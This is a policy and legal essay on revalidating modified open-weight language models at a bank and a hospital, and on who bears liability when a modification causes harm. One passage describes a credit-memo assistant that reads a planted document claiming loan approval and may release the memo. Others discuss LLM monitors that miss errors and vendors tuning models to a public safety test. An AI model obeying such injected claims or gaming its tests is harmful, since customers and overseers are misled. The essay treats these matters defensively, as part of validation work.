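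Published proposals contain parts of this package. Szpruch and colleagues propose an "evidence pack" for each capability, listing its known failure modes, the tests for them and the changes that should trigger new tests. They intend it for use inside a bank, but a developer could give something similar to the companies that modify its model. According to iason, the first Turing paper encourages banks to write contracts that require documents on intended use, limitations and test results, but a bank that downloads weights has no contract in which to ask for them.

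Developers have also done parts of this work for actual releases. NVIDIA describes signing each model version with the OpenSSF standard, which helps identify the version but not check how it behaves. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to see how much a malicious modifier could improve its abilities in biology and cyberattacks. This shows that a developer can test modifications before release, but the test was for catastrophic misuse, so the hospital couldn't use the results to judge whether a 4-bit copy still recognises an emergency.

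### Approving a range of changes in advance

Approving edits in advance could save an institution from calling a committee for each one, much as a PCCP lets a device maker avoid repeated submissions. According to iason, the first Turing paper recommends documenting an "operational envelope", the range of conditions in which the bank has validated the system. To find the envelope's limits, the bank varies the prompts, adds irrelevant documents and makes tools unavailable.

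For its assistant, the bank might approve any prompt edit that changes tone or length but not the safety instructions, any document from its published product guides, and any temperature up to 0.7. It could test the extremes together, such as the prompt for the shortest replies with the longest documents and the highest temperature. Two extremes for each of three settings make eight combinations. A model can still fail between the extremes, so each version the bank installs should also pass the fixed test.

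Ordinary software can make some changes less risky. Szpruch and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts credit memos and reads an outside document containing the claim that the credit committee has approved the loan. If the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, the assistant may treat the claim as proof of approval and release the memo. In their alternative, a separate program allows release only when an authenticated record of approval exists, so nothing the model reads or writes can replace that record.

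The bank could control its repayment tool the same way, and no new adapter could weaken the rule. Revalidation could then focus on what the assistant tells customers. No simple rule can decide whether a reply to someone in despair is good enough, so that part will always need judgement and repeated testing.

### Monitoring and rollback

Testing before release can't cover everything customers will write. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025) describes a second language model that checks a sample of the assistant's messages against a list of statements about how the assistant should behave. Compliant messages go into an archive, and questionable ones can go to a dashboard for people to review.

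Szpruch and colleagues warn against using a language model as the main control over important decisions, because it may approve an answer that sounds right but is wrong. Using one to select messages for human review is less risky, as long as nobody assumes the rest are safe.

A random sample could also miss rare emergencies. Suppose the bank has 10,000 conversations a month and customers mention suicide in 20 of them. If it samples 5% at random, there is about a 36% chance that the sample contains none of the 20. The bank should also search every conversation for words that suggest danger and review every match, while keeping the random sample to catch emergencies described in unusual wording. Goel's *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* reports that senior staff from banks, insurers and regulators at an April 2026 workshop considered timely detection of harmful failures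 one of the hardest things to demonstrate.

When monitoring finds a problem, the bank needs a complete earlier configuration to restore, because putting the old weights back under the new prompt would create an untested combination. It makes sense to practise a rollback before one is urgently needed. Each conversation log should include the number of the configuration that produced it, so that staff can find and contact the customers who received bad answers.

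### Withdrawing a faulty base model

Going back to an earlier configuration won't help if the fault is in the developer's original weights, because the earlier version will probably have it too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes that AI systems with a shared base model will fail together, and gives a firm no credit for diversification if it runs several of them. The bank's emergency fallback should therefore use a different base model or be a system without one, such as a fixed menu that leads to a member of staff.

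Suppose the developer announces that its model gives dangerous advice whenever a message combines two particular subjects. The bank and the hospital could respond in these steps:

1. Search their bills of materials for every system whose lineage includes the faulty weights. Searching for the developer's hash among the files in use would miss the 4-bit copies.
2. Run the developer's test for the fault on each system, since fine-tuning may have made it better or worse.
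3. Switch off the affected systems or restrict their use, and review past conversations for the same fault.
4. Fully revalidate any repaired version before using it, including the vendor's new adapter and the new 4-bit file.

The hospital might keep its assistant running for appointment requests while staff answer messages about symptoms. This only works if the hospital learns of the developer's announcement. The developer can't notify users it doesn't know about, so each deployer needs a named person who checks for announcements.

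### The bank and the hospital, change by change

The table applies the procedure to each change in the hypothetical chain. It assumes that the bank and the hospital finish preparing their assistants before anyone uses them. They can then run short tests as they make changes and one full validation on the finished product. The short tests show which change caused a problem, and the full validation covers the combination that people will use.

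| Change | Test at the bank | Test at the hospital | Who approves | What goes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor fine-tunes the developer's model | Compare with the original on fraud, distress and ordinary customer questions | Compare with the original on danger signs, dosing and subjects outside medicine | The vendor approves its release; the deployer's validator accepts it for further work | Signatures, hashes, lineage, training data and settings |
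| The deployer quantizes it to 4 bits | Fixed safety test on the 16-bit and 4-bit copies | The same, with extra messages about emergencies | The validator | Method, calibration text, serving software, cache precision and new hash |
| The deployer adds document search | Fixed test with and without documents | The same, checking whether replies omit warnings in the guidelines | The validator | Dated copy of the documents and search settings |
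| The deployer writes a system prompt | Full validation of the finished assistant | Full validation, including whether nurses correct bad drafts | Bank: the model approver, after independent review. Hospital: its AI committee, including a clinician from outside the project | Full prompt, results, limits on use and the first approved configuration |
| The deployer rewrites the prompt | Fixed test against the first approved configuration | The same, counting warnings that the new replies leave out | The validator if it passes; otherwise the original approver decides after full revalidation | Both prompts, results and the total rise so far |

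At the bank, the product team would run the tests and the validator would check them, as Szpruch and colleagues recommend. If the hospital has no independent risk department, a doctor or nurse who didn't work on the assistant could act as validator, with help from someone who understands the statistics. The hospital should also ask at each step whether the change would bring the assistant under medical device law, because passing a safety test would not replace any authorisation the law requires.

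The last change, the new prompt, looks the least important. Suppose it makes replies half as long, and nurses like them. On the fixed test, the replies still mention chest pain but more often leave out the advice to call an ambulance. The hospital can keep using the old prompt while someone rewrites the new one to preserve that advice. Without a recorded copy of the first approved version, the hospital would have only the nurses' favourable opinion to go on.

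### Cost and smaller institutions

Banks already find model validation expensive. At a roundtable with ten banks and building societies in October 2025, participants told the consultancy Oliver Wyman that meeting the PRA's principles had required significantly more staff. They also said teams need clarity on who should test AI outputs. People may avoid validation if it is too slow, which a panellist at the workshop Goel describes gave as a reason to build tests quickly. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that most banks skipped validation of Microsoft's Copilot by classifying it as a productivity tool.

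The fixed test reduces the work of revalidating small changes. Running 1,000 messages five times each would give the bank 5,000 answers. With the judge described earlier, which flags about 2.9% of answers when 1% are harmful, staff would have about 144 to read. Reading them at two minutes each would take about five hours, plus some time for a random sample of the rest. Writing the 1,000 messages and agreeing on the pass marks would take much longer, but the bank could reuse them. It could also review similar tools as a group if they have little potential for harm, a practice described in iason's summary of the second Turing report.

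Even five hours for each prompt edit may be too much for a small clinic, which would also struggle to write the test messages. It could instead choose from a short menu of complete configurations that the vendor has tested, check the signature and run a small set of local messages through the model. This would give it less freedom to adapt the model. Several clinics could also share a test and a validator, although each would still need to check that its own patients' messages resembled those in the test.

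### Tuning to the test

A published safety test will gradually lose its value if modifiers train on it. Participants at Goel's workshop raised Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A vendor could fine-tune its model on the developer's test messages, perhaps without realising they were in its training data, and then report excellent results. The bank should therefore keep some test messages private. If the vendor's model does much better on the public messages than on private ones of similar difficulty, the public score is suspect.

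The bank's own staff can cause the same problem by rewriting a prompt until it passes. Adding new messages to the test helps, but the new scores normally can't be compared with the old ones. With open weights, a bank that has kept its first approved configuration can run it on the new messages too and compare both versions on the same test. A customer of a closed model may be unable to do this because the vendor has withdrawn the old version.

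### Combinations nobody has tested

Szpruch and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities can interact in ways that separate tests don't reveal, which weakens the case for reusing evidence. The safest rule is to approve only complete configurations. This becomes expensive for the bank described earlier, whose four adapters, three levels of quantization and five prompts can be combined into 60 configurations.

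Software testers often handle this problem by testing every pair of parts together at least once. The bank could do this with 20 configurations, one for each combination of adapter and prompt, if it spread the three levels of quantization evenly among them. These would pair every adapter with every level of quantization, so they could reveal two changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. They could miss a failure that needs a particular combination of all three. The 20 tests would therefore help rule out bad pairs, but the bank would still have to validate the exact configuration it wants to use.

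## Who should answer when a modification makes a model less safe?

If a modified model harms a bank's customer, the bank's supervisor will normally hold the bank responsible, but the customer may also be able to sue the vendor that fine-tuned the model or the developer that released it. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law will treat a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer, while US law is less settled. The fairest approach is probably to let anyone harmed recover full compensation from any responsible company, and let the companies divide the cost according to what each controlled and knew.

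### Testing, regulation and compensation

A company can be responsible for testing a model, for explaining a failure to a regulator, or for compensating an injured person. These duties often fall on different organisations, as the table shows for two of the hypothetical products.

| | The bank's assistant | The vendor's triage product |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to test it | The bank's product team and independent validator | The vendor, as manufacturer |
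| Who answers to the regulator | The bank and, in Britain, a named senior manager | The vendor |
| Whom an injured person might sue | The bank, the vendor or the developer | The hospital, the nurse, the vendor or the developer |

A party that meets one of these duties must still meet the others. The vendor could pass every test in its change control plan and still owe compensation for a defect that the tests missed. A bank can satisfy its supervisor by promptly fixing a fault, but the customer who received the bad answer may still have a claim.

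### The EU's new liability law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its purpose and foreseeable use. Software counts as a product, and the provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer.

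The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient whose heart attack went untreated could therefore claim under it, but a bank customer who lost savings after bad advice would need another law.

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and each member state must write them into national law by then. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a country that misses the deadline, a patient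 generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

Products already on the market stay under the old rules, which date from 1985, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification may bring an older product under the new rules. An assistant that the bank installed in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules when the bank loads a new adapter.

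### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. If product safety law defines a substantial modification for that kind of product, as it does for high-risk AI systems, the same definition applies here. Otherwise, the change must meet two conditions:

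- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Suppose the bank quantizes the vendor's model to 4 bits and the model's replies to people in crisis get worse. Because the risk has increased, the outcome depends on whether the vendor foresaw 4-bit copies in its risk assessment. If it did, the bank's change isn't a substantial modification. This gives the vendor an awkward incentive to leave likely changes out of its assessment, though omitting an obvious one could count against it in other ways.

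The bank may be a manufacturer anyway, because the definition includes organisations that develop products for their own use. A bank that combines a model, a prompt and a document search into an assistant probably fits that definition. The vendor is a manufacturer too, because it sells the fine-tuned model under its own name.

A company that counts as a manufacturer only because it modified a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but a language model has no such obvious parts, and quantization or a new adapter can affect any of its answers. A company that only rewrote the prompt might have a stronger case if it could show that the model gave the same dangerous answer with the old prompt.

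### What the original developer answers for

The developer can be liable as the maker of a component. If its weights were defective and made the finished assistant defective, the injured person can claim from the developer as well as the assistant's manufacturer. The developer has a defence if the fault came from the assistant's design or its manufacturer's instructions. It can also try to show that the defect probably arose after it released the weights.

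That last defence fails if the defect came from a substantial modification within the developer's control, and "control" includes authorising or consenting to a modification. Open-weight licences generally give everyone permission to modify the model. The directive doesn't settle whether such general permission counts as consent, and this is one of the most important questions it leaves open for open-weight models. Under its introductory text, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to forbid it. A licence goes further by granting written permission. If a court treated the licence as consent, the developer could be liable for fine-tuning by a company it had never heard of, a harsh result that a court may well avoid.

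Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university releases a model this way and a vendor builds it into a product, the vendor, not the university, is liable for defects in the weights. A company can supply free products as part of its business, so a developer that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services might not qualify for the exemption. The exemption is also written for software with openly shared source code, so it's unclear whether it covers a model whose developer published only the weights.

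If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the company that pays can then seek contributions from the others. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to seek a contribution from a small software company whose component it uses. This agreement does not affect the injured person's rights.

### Suppliers of components in US law

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, but many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law. Under its component-parts rule, as the AI Laws blog describes it, the supplier of a component can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and this made the product defective.

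A federal court in Florida applied the rule to a language model in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the court let the claim against Google proceed on the theory that the company had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, lists the supporting allegations, including that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app and given Character Technologies access to its cloud infrastructure.

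The court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true. Google disputed them, telling ABC that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, so it never decided whether Google was liable (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

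The ruling offers limited help to someone suing the developer of an open-weight model. Google allegedly worked closely with the app's maker, while the developer in the hypothetical chain has no dealings with the bank. Publishing weights would hardly count as substantial participation in designing the bank's assistant. The customer would probably have to prove that the original weights were defective, which is difficult if they were safe until somebody fine-tuned them.

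### Malpractice and negligence

A patient may have a simpler claim against the people who provided the care. To prove malpractice, which is negligence by a professional, the patient has to show that a clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. If a nurse sends a draft that ignores the patient's chest pain, the claim can focus on what the nurse should have noticed, and the patient doesn't have to prove what quantization did to the model. The hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence.

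This makes it easier to sue the nurse and the hospital than the companies that shaped most of the model. The hospital could also be negligent in its own right if it altered the model without testing it properly.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant winning with this argument, but it cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada tried a similar one. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger $812.02.

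The California law names modifiers but doesn't specify how to divide the loss. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen and the fault of others, so the hospital could still blame the vendor, though not the model.

### The proposed AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a national right to sue over harmful AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and two more senators joined as cosponsors in March 2026. In August, the bill tracker PolicyRisk still listed it as introduced, with no further progress.

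The bill would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. The vendor would probably count as a developer, because the bill treats fine-tuning as part of a product's design. Unlike the EU directive, the bill also covers financial injury, so it could help a bank customer who lost money.

Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would make a deployer liable as a developer if it made a substantial modification, meaning a deliberate change to a system's purpose, function or design that the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated. Open-weight developers expect people to quantize and fine-tune their models, and their licences usually allow it. A bank could therefore argue that its 4-bit copy was not a substantial modification,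 and the developer could argue that its weights were safe when it released them. An injured customer might then have no claim under the bill against either. State negligence law could fill this gap, because the bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

Under the bill, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts, the deployer could be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been, and could try to recover the money afterwards. A bank that chose a model from a foreign developer beyond the courts' reach would be taking on that risk.

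### What open-weight licences disclaim

Many developers publish weights under standard software licences. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache License 2.0, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences provide the material "as is", without warranties, and exclude the developer's liability for damage from its use. The Apache licence makes an exception where the law requires otherwise. It also lets a company that redistributes the model offer its own warranty, but only if that company protects the original contributors from any resulting claims.

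These terms may stop the bank from recovering its own losses from the developer, but they don't bind the bank's customer, who never accepted the licence and may not know which model the bank uses. A contract can't normally take away the rights of someone who is not a party to it.

The European Union's directive goes further and bars any contract from limiting a manufacturer's liability toward the injured person. The AI LEAD Act would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable, including those in a developer's contracts with deployers.

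Contracts still affect who finally bears the cost. The vendor could promise to reimburse the bank for any compensation it pays for harm caused by the vendor's fine-tuning. But if the vendor went bankrupt, the promise would be worth little, and the bank would still have to pay the customer. A bank that downloads the weights usually has no such promise from the developer, and national law would determine whether the licence also blocked the bank from claiming contribution from the developer.

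### Four views of who should pay

Existing arguments about AI liability can be applied to the hypothetical chain, though most of the people and institutions that made them were not thinking about open weights.

One view is that **the modifier** should answer. The directive takes this view of substantial modifications, on the grounds that a company that changes a product outside its maker's control is responsible for making sure it is still safe. The modifier knows what data it used and has both versions of the model, so it can easily compare them. This rule would also encourage developers to keep publishing weights, because they would not be liable for other people's changes. Its weakness is that the modifier may be a small company with few assets.

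One candidate is the deployer. In the Air Canada case, tribunal member Christopher Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, similarly argued that those who benefit from AI must accept its risks. A bank's customers know the bank and have no reason to know its vendor. The bank also chose the final configuration and can switch the model off. But a deployer can't easily find a flaw that the developer has hidden, and a small hospital may lack the staff to look.

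**The upstream developer.** Senator Josh Hawley compares AI to a toy car. If the car is defective and injures a child, the parents can sue its maker (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that clear liability would encourage developers to design AI responsibly. One improvement to the original weights can protect the users of thousands of later versions. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Under broad liability, open-weight developers might stop publishing weights, since they can't control what people do with them.

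**Each party in proportion to its control and knowledge.** TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 316 partly because they feared it would exclude evidence about foreseeability and the fault of others. Companies benefit from being able to blame one another, but dividing responsibility fairly also requires this evidence. Under the AI LEAD Act's version of this rule, a developer and a deployer that both contributed to a harm would each answer for the part their own conduct caused. Dividing responsibility this way takes time and expert evidence, and an injured person may be unable to wait that long or pay for the experts.

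The table compares what each organisation can do.

| | Vendor (modifier) | Bank or hospital (deployer) | Upstream developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it foresee the loss? | It knows its training data, but less about the final users | It knows its users and what they ask | It can foresee common modifications, but not this particular one |
| What can it detect most cheaply? | Damage from its own fine-tuning | Failures of the finished configuration | Flaws in the original weights |
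| How can it prevent the loss? | Change the training or withhold the model | Reject the configuration or limit its use | Repair the weights or warn people before release |
| Can it pay? | Perhaps not, if it is small | A bank usually can; a small hospital may struggle | Often, but it may be abroad or exempt |

The main argument for dividing the cost is that no organisation is best placed on every question. The last row is a reason to let the injured person recover the full amount from whichever company can pay, because otherwise a patient could win a case against a bankrupt vendor and receive nothing.

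### A vendor that skipped a safety test

Suppose the vendor usually compares each new adapter with the original model on messages that mention danger signs. To meet a deadline, it skips this test and tells the hospital only that the new adapter is more accurate. The hospital checks its accuracy and starts using it. A patient mentions chest pain, a nurse sends a draft that doesn't address it, and the patient has a heart attack. In a later test, the original model misses 2% of danger signs and the vendor's version misses 12%.

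American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the test would have cost $10,000, there was a 5% chance that the fine-tuning had caused serious damage, and that damage would cost patients $2 million on average before anyone noticed. The expected loss is $100,000, ten times the cost of the test, so skipping it was negligent.

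All four views either place much of the responsibility on the vendor or easily allow for it. The vendor made the change, could have detected the damage most easily, and may count as a developer under the AI LEAD Act. The hospital should still bear a share, because it changed its configuration without testing for emergencies and its nurse didn't read the message carefully. The upstream developer bears little responsibility unless it gave misleading advice about fine-tuning.

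The EU directive would make the patient's claim easier, because they would only need to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. The skipped test would matter more when the vendor and hospital divided the cost.

### A weakness the developer did not disclose

Now suppose the developer discovered before release that its model sometimes encourages self-harm when a message mentions both debt and a recent bereavement. The developer published the weights without disclosing this. The vendor and the bank tested messages about debt and messages about bereavement, but no messages about both. A customer writes about both, receives a dangerous reply and is injured.

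Here the developer should bear most of the cost. Only the developer knew of the danger, and it could have used one sentence in its documentation to tell the others what to test. Making the vendor or bank pay the full cost might encourage them to test more, but they couldn't test every pair of subjects a customer might mention.

The law could still require the vendor or the bank to pay first. Under the European Union's directive, the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defective components it has built in, as well as for its own work. Manufacturers can escape liability if the most advanced available knowledge could not have revealed the defect, but this defence would probably fail here because the developer had found the weakness with existing methods. Some member states also restrict the defence, and Finland excludes it altogether, according to Reed Smith.

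The vendor or bank could then seek a contribution from the developer. But if the developer had released the weights outside any commercial activity, it would be exempt from the directive, and the vendor or bank would need another legal basis for its claim. A bank therefore has a strong reason to find out why a developer gives its model away.

Open weights make the weakness easier to prove. The customer's expert can download the original model and send it the same message. If it gives the same dangerous reply, the vendor's fine-tuning probably didn't create the problem. Proving that the developer knew about the weakness would still require its internal records.

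### Changes that passed separately

In the last case, the vendor's adapter passes its tests at 16 bits. The hospital then quantizes the model to 4 bits, relying on published tests in which the same method did little harm to the developer's original model. Nobody tests the two changes together. The resulting assistant often leaves out the advice to call an ambulance, and a patient dies. The table gives invented failure rates on emergency messages.

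| Configuration | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Original model at 16 bits | 1% |
| Vendor's adapter at 16 bits | 2% |
| Original model at 4 bits | 2% |
| Vendor's adapter at 4 bits | 9% |

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Removing the adapter would lower the failure rate from 9% to 2%, so the adapter appears responsible for 7 of every 9 failures, or 78%. Removing the quantization has the same effect, so together the two changes seem to account for 156% of the failures. These percentages therefore can't be used to divide the damages.

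One way around this is to average each change's effect over both orders. If the adapter comes first, it adds 1 percentage point and quantization adds 7. If quantization comes first, it adds 1 point and the adapter adds 7. Each change adds 4 points on average, which suggests an equal split of the 8-point increase. But this calculation treats the vendor and hospital alike, even though only the hospital had the finished combination and could have tested it.

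The views differ most in this case. Blaming the modifier doesn't single out one party, because the vendor and the hospital both modified the model. Blaming the developer is hard to justify when its original weights performed well. Holding the hospital responsible as the deployer gives a clear answer and encourages the right test, so it should probably bear the larger share of the cost. The vendor should pay more if it advertised its adapter as suitable for 4-bit use, and most of the cost if it supplied the 4-bit version itself.

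### Where proof of cause breaks down

An injured person may be unable to prove that a modification caused a particular bad answer, even when it clearly made the model worse. If the failure rate was p₀ before a change and p₁ after it, the share of failures caused by the change is at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The share is higher if the change also repaired some earlier failures. For the vendor that skipped its test, the formula gives (12 − 2) / 12, or 83%. This would be good evidence in a US civil case, where the claimant generally has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true.

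Harm from a smaller change is much harder to prove. Suppose an adapter raises the failure rate from 3% to 4% without fixing any of the original failures. Among 100 patients who received dangerous replies, about 25 received them because of the adapter. Each patient can show only a 25% chance of being one of those 25, so all 100 could lose their claims against the vendor. They might still succeed against the hospital, because they wouldn't need to prove the adapter was at fault if the whole assistant was unsafe.

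With open weights, an expert can test the patient's own message instead of relying on the average. Suppose the expert sends that message 200 times to each version, and the old version gives a dangerous reply 4 times (2%) and the new one 120 times (60%). There is then about a 97% chance that the modification caused the patient's bad reply. This test is only possible if the hospital kept the message and both complete configurations, which is another reason to keep the records described earlier.

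Even then, the patient has to show that the reply caused the injury. The nurse might have caught the error, or the patient might have ignored good advice. A cardiologist may also doubt that an ambulance would have arrived in time.

The European Union's directive eases some of these difficulties. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", so the outcome may depend on the country.

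These presumptions help the patient but don't determine how the vendor and hospital should divide the compensation. They could settle much of this in advance by agreeing in their contract who will test the finished combination. If that party skipped the test, it would pay the larger share, even if nobody could later work out which change caused the harm.
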